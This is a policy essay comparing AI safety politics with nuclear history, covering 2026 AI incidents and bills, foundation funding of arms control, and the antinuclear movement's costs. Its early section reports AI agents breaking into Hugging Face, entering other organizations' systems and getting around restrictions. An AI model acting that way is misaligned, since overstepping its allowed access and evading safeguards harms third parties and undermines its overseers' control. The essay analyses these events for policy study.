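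The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had a similar effect. Eisenhower had asked an outside panel that spring to study civil defence. A month after the launch, it recommended spending much more on missiles and fallout shelters. Eisenhower resisted most of this, but the panel's warnings leaked. Democrats accused him of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the United States was ahead, but Kennedy's administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

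A scare about a rival is particularly likely to speed up a race, while a scare about a shared danger gives both sides a reason to cooperate. The same event can be both, as the Cuban missile crisis was. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", and many people in Washington saw the model as a reason for American companies to move faster.

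### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had authorized the attack. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. More incidents followed in September. The main responses were:

- 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role two days earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
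- August: OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic that it had suspended some of its riskier training and tests.
- September: Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies.
- Late September: OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around its restrictions, and reportedly shelved a planned release.
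- 29 September: President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House.
- 3 November: Democrats won both houses of Congress.
- 3 December: the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines.

#### Voluntary and binding measures

None of these steps created a binding federal rule for AI models. The companies decided how long the pauses lasted. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House task force in charge of the accord adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

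Under the accord, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the government has announced no penalty for companies that don't hire one.

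The most important binding rules came from the states, and legislators wrote them before the incidents, so the July attack can't have caused them. California passed its law on catastrophic risk in 2025. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, in June 2025, though the act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

Investigations can force companies to hand over evidence, but they don't set safety rules. According to Axios, the trade commission's inquiry also began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it is unclear whether the incidents led to it.

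#### What the election showed

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

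Republicans would probably have lost seats anyway. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone worried about rogue agents.

Candidates' wins and losses are not much clearer evidence. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has funding from Anthropic, backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won. Its industry-backed rival, Leading the Future, backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them won, but many of the 48 were running in safe seats.

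Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The measures are binding, but they apply to buildings and land rather than to what a model may do. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

Congress may similarly find it easier to respond to the economic side of AI. Signé describes a 2024 study in which Schiff found that public attention on social media influenced policymakers' discussion of AI's economic effects but not of its ethics. If that still holds, public anger about AI could produce laws on electricity prices and jobs while leaving the control of AI agents to the companies.

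#### Which proposals were ready?

The AI Kill Switch Act, which was ready first, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Sponsors who respond within two days get attention more easily but have little time to study what went wrong.

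Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June, a month before the attack. As introduced, it would have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would have done the same. After the election, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor rewrote it so that it would not override stronger state laws.

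According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three substantial bills were available by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

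Congress therefore has a problem and several proposals, but it may not have enough officials willing to act. AP found no consensus on what a final law should include, and Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry. Supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House to override him, so Democrats would have to win over at least 11 senators and about 31 representatives from outside their caucus.

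Political scientists who have extended Kingdon's work distinguish the window for getting a proposal onto the agenda from a later window for adopting it, when vetoes and party numbers matter most. The incidents of 2026 clearly opened the agenda window. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

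### The case against waiting for a warning

Saving effort until the next serious accident, in the expectation that officials will listen then, works only if several things go right. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that a visible accident comes before a catastrophe, a 50% chance that a sound proposal and a willing government are then in place, and a 50% chance that the government chooses restraint over a faster race. The strategy would succeed only 15% of the time. If advance work raised the second chance to 80%, the total would rise to 24%, so preparation would help but wouldn't make waiting safe.

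With AI, the first warning might be the catastrophe itself. Nuclear accidents could be survivable because a bomb that fell from a plane usually did not explode. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, they might not get a second chance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette, in which a player can survive several pulls of the trigger without any warning that the next will be fatal.

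A crisis can also reassure people if it ends without disaster. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, and some officials took this as proof that careful leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation. Hugging Face recovered from the July attack, so an executive could cite the recovery as evidence that companies can contain their mistakes. Public alarm also tends to fade once people see what they would have to give up for a solution.

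Advocates who expect a warning to help can reply that governments rarely adopt burdensome limits in calm times. The record partly supports them, since Khrushchev rejected the limited test ban two months before the missile crisis and accepted it nine months after. But the ABM Treaty followed no accident, and governments could agree on the test ban in 1963 only because diplomats and scientists had been working on it since the 1950s.

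Some of that work has begun for AI. According to Lau and colleagues, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, which plans to investigate the causes of any serious malfunction and advise Congress on a response. The caucus could help Congress write a bill better suited to the next accident than the Kill Switch Act is to the last one. It would still depend on companies to report what happened, and Anthropic's disclosure in July came three months after the incidents began.

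## Foundation money and what happens when funders leave

Advocates are better able to use a crisis if they already have a proposal, but they need funding during the years when there is little interest in it. In American nuclear policy, a few private foundations have provided much of that funding. Their grants were tiny compared with what governments spend on nuclear weapons, but many organizations had little other income. The MacArthur Foundation, then the field's largest funder, made its last nuclear grants in 2022. AI safety groups also rely heavily on one donor, so they have reason to study what followed.

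### What private money bought

Before the MacArthur Foundation left the field, GiveWell's *Nuclear Security* estimated that major American foundations spent about $30 million a year on nuclear weapons issues. Most of the money supported policy research and university training in the United States, and some went to advocacy and unofficial (Track II) talks. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, writes that people like him could not have made a career of arms control without foundation money.

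Foundations also paid to bring experts and officials together at dinners in Washington, week-long seminars for legislators and meetings between American and Soviet scientists. MacArthur, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the W. Alton Jones Foundation supported the verification work of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which took seismometers to Kazakhstan.

Local organizing received some money too. The Ploughshares Fund has supported national campaign groups such as MoveOn and local ones such as Tri-Valley CAREs in California. The fund credits its grantees with helping win two House votes in 2019, one to cancel money for a low-yield warhead and one to prohibit unauthorized strikes on Iran. Neither measure survived negotiations with the Senate.

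#### Did foundations favour experts?

Some foundations had supported activists before the Freeze. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Ford and two Rockefeller foundations spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. Ploughshares began in 1981. Carnegie started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, when the Freeze was near its peak, mainly to revive the academic study of international security and improve knowledge of US-Soviet relations. MacArthur became a major funder soon afterwards.

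Critics say the foundations favoured experts over grassroots groups, and GiveWell's breakdown of the spending supports this claim. American law gave the foundations one reason to do so, since it bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying. A research institute can easily work within that rule, but a group that wants voters to press Congress for a particular bill has more difficulty.

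The preference had a downside. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which drew on interviews with grantees and other experts, concluded that the field had not engaged the public in building political power, and that the same people had led it for decades. Ploughshares now wants money to hire and train organizers outside Washington. None of this shows that foundations caused the Freeze's decline, since many of its supporters lost interest once Reagan was negotiating.

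### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The best case for paying experts is the American programme that helped dismantle the Soviet arsenal. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years. With this grant and money from Carnegie, John Steinbruner of Brookings, Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford studied "cooperative security", the idea that rivals could work together to secure and reduce their weapons. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) traces how this research reached Congress, using participants' recollections and later studies.

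In August 1991 hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and looked likely to break up. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, met Gorbachev in Moscow and returned convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed to pay for this, and for humanitarian aid, from the defence budget. Many in Congress saw the plan as foreign aid to an old enemy, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November.

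Carter's group at Harvard had just completed a study with Carnegie money. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) warned that Soviet control over the weapons could break down and recommended American help to prevent it. On 19 November, six days after Nunn and Aspin gave up, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter briefed them, then stayed behind with their aides to draft a bill.

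Two days later, Carter repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties. Several who had opposed the first plan changed their minds, and on 25 November the Senate approved the new one by 86 to 8. President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

According to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, the Pentagon could move $400 million from its budget to the Nunn-Lugar programme in the programme's first year. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine. Congress then extended the programme to cover converting weapons factories and housing former missile officers. Perry and Carter later ran it from the Pentagon.

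American contractors separated warheads from missiles and took them to secure sites in Russia. The work helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons they had inherited. Lugar reported that by December 2009 the programme had dismantled or eliminated:

- 7,514 nuclear warheads
- 768 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites
- 651 submarine-launched missiles and 32 nuclear submarines
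- 155 bombers
- 960 metric tons of chemical weapons

#### How much credit do the foundations deserve?

Nunn had worried about Soviet weapons before he saw the Harvard study, and his staff were already working on a similar plan. Soviet officials had also come to Washington that autumn to ask for help, and they made "a very compelling case", according to the 1992 article *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*.

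Nunn had to withdraw the first proposal, and the Senate passed the second less than two weeks later. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Carter's briefing, because the second proposal also had a Republican sponsor and focused more on weapons. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly.

MacArthur's $5 million grant to Brookings was one-eightieth of the government money available in the programme's first year, so even a small share of the credit for the programme would justify the grant's cost.

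### MacArthur's exit

A foundation can leave for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. The W. Alton Jones Foundation dissolved in the early 2000s, when the family that controlled it divided the money among new foundations with other priorities. In 2005 the Kirsch Foundation's *The Nuclear Weapons Crisis* reported that work on peace and security had lost a third of its annual funding. The end of the Jones Foundation probably explains a good part of that loss.

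The MacArthur Foundation gave more warning. It had spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2015 it made the subject one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with very ambitious goals. This one aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium usable in weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur hoped to see stronger nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025 and a global agreement on these materials by 2030.

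Toma (2022) estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that MacArthur provided about $15 million of the about $47 million that private donors gave to nuclear issues each year, or roughly a third. The estimate used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors. Some people in the field thought MacArthur's share was closer to half.

#### What the evaluators found

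MacArthur hired the consulting firm ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) counted 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations. It found that grantees had kept experts and officials from rival countries talking, and had contributed to the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and to American research on safer submarine fuel.

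The evaluators called many of the gains "palliative", meaning they slowed a decline without reversing it. Meanwhile, the United States had left the INF Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies Treaty. Grantees had little influence on President Trump's top officials. The evaluators saw no clear, plausible way for the grants to achieve the goals for 2025 and 2030.

The evaluators were unsure why. The political climate was hostile, but the programme's plan also had gaps, and their data may have missed some effects. An effort to abolish weapons material by treaty was likely to struggle under a president who distrusted treaties, so the evaluation is better evidence against MacArthur's choice of goal than against its grantees.

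#### The final grants

MacArthur decided to leave at the end of 2020. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, date the announcement to February 2021 and repeat the evaluators' reason, that the foundation saw no line of sight to its goals within the programme's timeframe. It promised about $30 million in final grants, awarded the last of them in 2022 and expected all projects to finish in 2024. Most of the money had one of four purposes, and evaluators later rated the progress on each:

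| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the main existing organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |
| Bring in new people and groups | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce security risks as nuclear power expands | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |

The grants to bring new people into the field only partly succeeded. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. One organization planned to put its last grant into an endowment for a permanent fellowship, which would keep at least one post funded if another donor left.

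### What happened to the field

Estimates of the funding gap left by MacArthur's withdrawal depend on whether they include new donors. Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year from 2024, with roughly $42 million remaining, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and pools their money, planned to give about $10 million a year. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, by Christian Ruhl, put the total after the withdrawal at about $30 million. The difference between the two totals is close to Longview's planned giving.

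Funding had begun to fall before MacArthur announced its decision. Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes database totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. A few large multi-year grants can distort these annual figures, and the latest totals may have been incomplete, but MacArthur clearly did not cause the whole decline.

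Replacement money has been modest. By 2024 nearly half of the ten main organizations that received final grants had found some, though most still doubted they could continue as before. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation (2025), by then the largest private funder of nuclear work, announced a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They promised up to $10.2 million, which they planned to distribute over two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and part of it came from donors already in the field.

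The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications. The consortium chose 12 projects, worth $5.44 million in total, according to the Carnegie Corporation. Some of the rejected proposals were surely weak, but an acceptance rate of about 2% shows that the field has plenty of people looking for work.

Even small funding losses could be serious. John Tierney, who heads the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reported that it lost a grant of $335,000 a year. The only bilateral US-China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues nearly collapsed for lack of money before Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to restart it, according to Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*. Ploughshares says that talented young advocates have left the field and important organizations have closed.

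The US government was cutting its own nuclear expertise at the same time. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nuclear staff at the Energy Department and proposed merging the State Department's two bureaus for arms control and non-proliferation. Experts who lost foundation-funded jobs therefore had fewer government jobs to move to.

#### Did policy change too?

There is good evidence that MacArthur's exit weakened the field, but hardly any that it has changed policy. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START because of the war in Ukraine, and Trump let the treaty expire. Another $15 million a year for American experts would probably not have changed either decision. The grantees had struggled to influence the first Trump administration even while MacArthur was funding them.

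The harm from funders leaving may not appear until governments become interested again. In November 1991, Nunn and Lugar had only a few days to act before Congress went home for the year, and Carter's group already had a finished study. If a future president wants to negotiate with China and Russia, fewer people may have worked out in advance what to propose and how to verify it.

### Should a funder leave when it sees no route to success?

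Money spent on a hopeless programme could do more good elsewhere. Toma thought MacArthur's exit would do serious harm, but also criticized funders who keep favourite organizations on "philanthropic life-support", giving them enough money to survive but too little to achieve much. The Ploughshares Fund has admitted that the field was "winning some battles but losing the war". A funder's departure can force organizations to merge, or to drop work that is no longer useful.

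But a funder that leaves whenever things are getting worse will undervalue work that slows the deterioration. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war rises from 1% to 1.5%, but would have risen to 1.6% without the grants. Anyone who compared the risk before and after would think the grants had failed, even though they kept the annual risk 0.1 percentage points lower than it would have been. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones so precisely.

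MacArthur's history is also an argument against requiring a visible route to a goal. When it made its 1989 grant to Brookings, hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to dissolve within three years, so nobody could have planned the Nunn-Lugar programme. MacArthur had good reason to abandon its goal of eliminating weapons material, but less reason to stop supporting the field's basic expertise. It could have kept funding fellowships and general support for much less than $15 million a year.

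### AI safety's dependence on a few donors

The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By most estimates, it provided more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024, a larger share than MacArthur had in Toma's data.

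AI safety has already lost one large donor without warning. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes in 2022. It collapsed that November along with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised them, and others faced demands to return what they had received.

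If Coefficient Giving left gradually, as MacArthur did, many technical researchers could find jobs at AI companies. Groups that criticize those companies or test their models independently would have fewer alternatives, so the field could lose much of its independence while keeping many of its people.

#### Money from AI company staff

AI company employees could soon give far more than any foundation. When Anthropic went public, its founders and employees held $433 billion. If they gave away 1% of that in one year, they would give about $4.3 billion, more than 90 times what private donors used to spend on nuclear issues. Much of it would go to other causes, but even a small part could transform AI safety.

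These donors have a conflict of interest that MacArthur did not have. A binding pause on frontier AI could sharply reduce the value of their shares, so a group campaigning for one would be asking them to fund a threat to their own wealth. Some may be willing, since many joined Anthropic because they feared AI. Others may prefer to fund research and light regulation. Their preferences can affect the field even if they give no instructions, because groups that want their money can guess what they would dislike.

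The money could also disappear quickly. If AI shares fell by 80%, donors might cancel gifts just after charities had hired staff in anticipation of them. If donors stopped giving because they disagreed with the campaigns, the most confrontational groups would probably lose funding first.

#### The case for concentrated funding

Supporters of concentrated funding reply that a single large donor can act quickly and wait a long time for results. It can back an unpopular idea without persuading a committee, and give an organization several years of unrestricted funding. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2015, years before most donors had heard of it. Toma argues that organizations need large, flexible, multi-year grants to take risks and attract talent.

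They are right about speed, but the record on patience is less reassuring, because MacArthur funded nuclear work for more than three decades and then ended its programme earlier than planned. Its staff later advised other funders to have a concrete exit plan from the start. Founders Pledge has also suggested a reserve fund in case a major donor leaves a field such as AI safety.

Having several donors helps only if they are unlikely to leave together. A group whose only donor has a 5% chance of leaving each year has about a 40% chance of losing all its money within ten years. With three such donors leaving independently, the chance of losing all three falls to about 6%. But Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, so a group that added donations from Anthropic employees to its Coefficient Giving support could still see both shrink in the same market crash.

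## Opposition to nuclear power and the charge that AI safety will repeat its harms

Unlike the campaign against nuclear weapons, the movement against nuclear power opposed a technology that supplied electricity for daily life, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to slow AI. Some critics of AI safety argue that this movement kept coal plants running and so caused far more deaths than reactors did. They expect limits on AI to do similar harm.

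### Andreessen's charge

The best-known version of this charge comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he calls the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He blames the Precautionary Principle, the idea that those introducing a technology should first show that it is safe. He recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. The country has never had many more than 110 reactors. He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die for lack of AI is "a form of murder".

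Andreessen again linked the two technologies in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation about AI and the growing support for nuclear power. In January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a discussion of the essay.

His account of the Precautionary Principle is doubtful. Historians usually trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s, so its first targets included coal smoke. A more careful argument does not depend on the principle's origin. In a 2020 book, the engineer Jack Devanney argues that regulators who must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" can demand another safety measure whenever plants become cheap enough to afford one. Officials also take the blame for an accident but get no credit for the deaths from coal smoke that a reactor prevents. An AI regulator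 could have the same incentives, since the public would hear about a harmful model it approved, but few people would know about a medicine it delayed.

Andreessen's charge holds only if campaigners stopped many reactors, fossil fuels replaced them, and the pollution killed more people than the reactors would have.

### Did campaigners stop the reactors?

American opponents of nuclear power began with hearings and lawsuits. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh each reactor's environmental effects itself, even if nobody had raised them at a hearing. The Commission had to redo its reviews of dozens of plants, and licensing nearly stopped for more than a year. Calvert Cliffs opened in 1975 anyway and still runs. In 1976 California banned new plants until the federal government had approved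 a way to dispose of nuclear waste.

Other opponents of nuclear power turned to direct action. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. One of the two planned reactors opened in 1990, years late, after the plant's main owner had gone bankrupt.

Delay is expensive because a utility has to pay for a reactor long before it can sell any electricity from it. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion and opens the plant ten years later. It will then owe $1.63 billion at 5% interest, or $3.11 billion at 12%. At 12%, four more years of delay from lawsuits would raise the debt to $4.89 billion. American interest rates rose sharply in the 1970s, so the same lawsuit added more to the cost of a plant in 1980 than it would have in 1965.

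Slower growth in electricity demand hurt the industry even where nobody sued. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, enough to double it in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis it grew by 2–3% a year, and at 2.5% it would rise by only 28% in a decade. Utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never came. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and by then they had cancelled dozens. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered in the five years after 1973. They also cancelled coal plants, which cannot be blamed on antinuclear campaigners.

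The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, came after the slump had begun. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. Regulators then imposed new requirements on every plant, including evacuation plans for the surrounding area. Opponents clearly stopped one finished plant, Shoreham on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion. Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation planning, and in 1989 the plant's owner agreed to close it before it had gone into commercial operation.

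#### Construction costs

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. American costs rose steeply, beginning with plants started in the late 1960s, before the largest protests and the Three Mile Island accident. French costs rose more slowly, and South Korean costs fell. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues objected that excluding interest hides the cost of slow construction, and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures.

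Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the construction costs of American nuclear plants and found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, although costs normally fall as builders gain experience. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the rise came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of the increase.

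These results weaken the claim that campaigners made nuclear power expensive but do not refute it. A new rule introduced during construction can force workers to wait or redo a wall, and the extra supervision then counts as a soft cost. Protesters are harder to blame for the poor productivity that Eash-Gates and colleagues found on recent projects.

#### Four countries compared

In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He looked at how easily opponents could take part in decisions and whether the government could carry out its policies.

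| | Opponents' access to decisions | Government's ability to carry out policy | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Limited | Strong | Most planned reactors went ahead |
| Sweden | Good | Strong | Parliament adopted a phase-out |
| United States | Good | Weak | Delay and stalemate |
| West Germany | Limited | Weak | Delay and stalemate |

France also had large protests. In 1977, tens of thousands of people marched on a reactor site at Creys-Malville, and one of them died in clashes with police. But a single state-owned utility was building the plants, and the courts gave opponents little help. Kitschelt concluded that political institutions strongly influenced what a movement could achieve. His explanation is persuasive for the period, though France also had more reason to keep building because it had little coal or oil of its own.

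Later events fit this account less well. Sweden's parliament decided in 1980, after a referendum, to close all the country's reactors by 2010. It had forced only two to close by then, and in 2010 it allowed replacements. Germany did give up nuclear power completely, although the movement in West Germany had reached a stalemate.

#### From Chernobyl to Germany's phase-out

In a few countries, voters decided directly whether to use nuclear power. In a 1978 referendum, 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed opening a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. Austria then built a coal-fired plant nearby, so the first part of Andreessen's argument is correct there. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl explosion, and their last reactors closed by 1990.

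West German opponents of nuclear power built a lasting organization. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the state government later gave up the project. Activists from such campaigns helped found the Green party in 1980. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual phase-out with the utilities. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010, which by one estimate was worth €73 billion in extra profit to the utilities.

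On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within days, German chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of her country's reactor lifetimes. Two weeks later the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed for almost six decades. On 30 June the German parliament voted to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022 (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, *Nuclear phase-out*, 2025). The last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023.

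Britain and France saw the same accident and kept their reactors. Germany differed largely because it had a strong antinuclear party and a phase-out plan it had only recently shelved. The 2023 comparison of protest movements estimated the effect of protest on the German phase-out at 10–30 percentage points, which looks low if it is meant to cover the whole movement since the 1970s. Campaigners bear much of the responsibility for the German decision but considerably less for the American slump.

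### What the lost electricity cost

The most widely cited figure in this debate comes from Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*. They asked how many people would have died if fossil fuels had produced all the world's nuclear electricity from 1971 to 2009. For each terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours, they used these average numbers of deaths from accidents and air pollution:

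- coal: 28.67
- natural gas: 2.82
- nuclear: 0.074

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity and that gas would have replaced the rest, which makes the replacement about 95% coal. Each TWh of nuclear power then prevents 0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.074, or about 27.3 deaths. Over the whole period, they estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. They thought the 4,900 might be far too high, because a United Nations committee had conclusively attributed only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl by 2006. Other researchers expect the accident to cause thousands more cancer deaths, spread too thinly for anyone to identify.

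If gas, rather than coal, had replaced half of the nuclear electricity, each TWh of nuclear power would have prevented about 15.7 deaths instead of 27.3. Coal's death rate is also uncertain by a factor of about four in each direction, so the estimate for 2000 to 2009 averages 76,000 prevented deaths a year but ranges from 19,000 to 300,000.

The energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticized the study. In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied assuming that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels or picking the worst figures for coal. They were harsher towards another critic, a member of an antinuclear group, comparing his reasoning to that of climate change deniers in *Response to comment by Rabilloud* (2013).

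The 1.84 million figure counts deaths prevented by existing reactors, which campaigners had failed to stop, but critics of the antinuclear movement often quote it as if campaigners had caused those deaths. In a 2017 paper, Peter Lang considered the plants that were never built. He estimated that nuclear power could have prevented between 4.2 million and 9.5 million more deaths by 2015 if early trends had continued. His estimate assumes that reactors would have kept getting cheaper and spreading faster, even though costs had risen and demand had weakened.

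Sweden showed that a determined government could build nuclear power quickly, though few governments were trying. It cut carbon dioxide emissions from its power sector by more than 75% in less than two decades, according to research that Loiacono and colleagues summarize. The 2015 study *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy* uses the Swedish record to model how nuclear power could replace most of the world's fossil-fuel electricity in about three decades.

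#### Germany

Researchers can estimate the German losses more precisely because the country closed working plants. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. Coal plants and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths. An earlier version estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total annual cost of $12 billion. They conclude that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident could have considered the policy worth its cost.

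Estimates of the total harm vary widely:

| | Deaths | Additional emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Pineda and colleagues | 5,800 | 230 million tonnes |
| WePlanet, web page | 19,200 | 730 million tonnes |
| WePlanet, revised report | 24,000 | not compared here |

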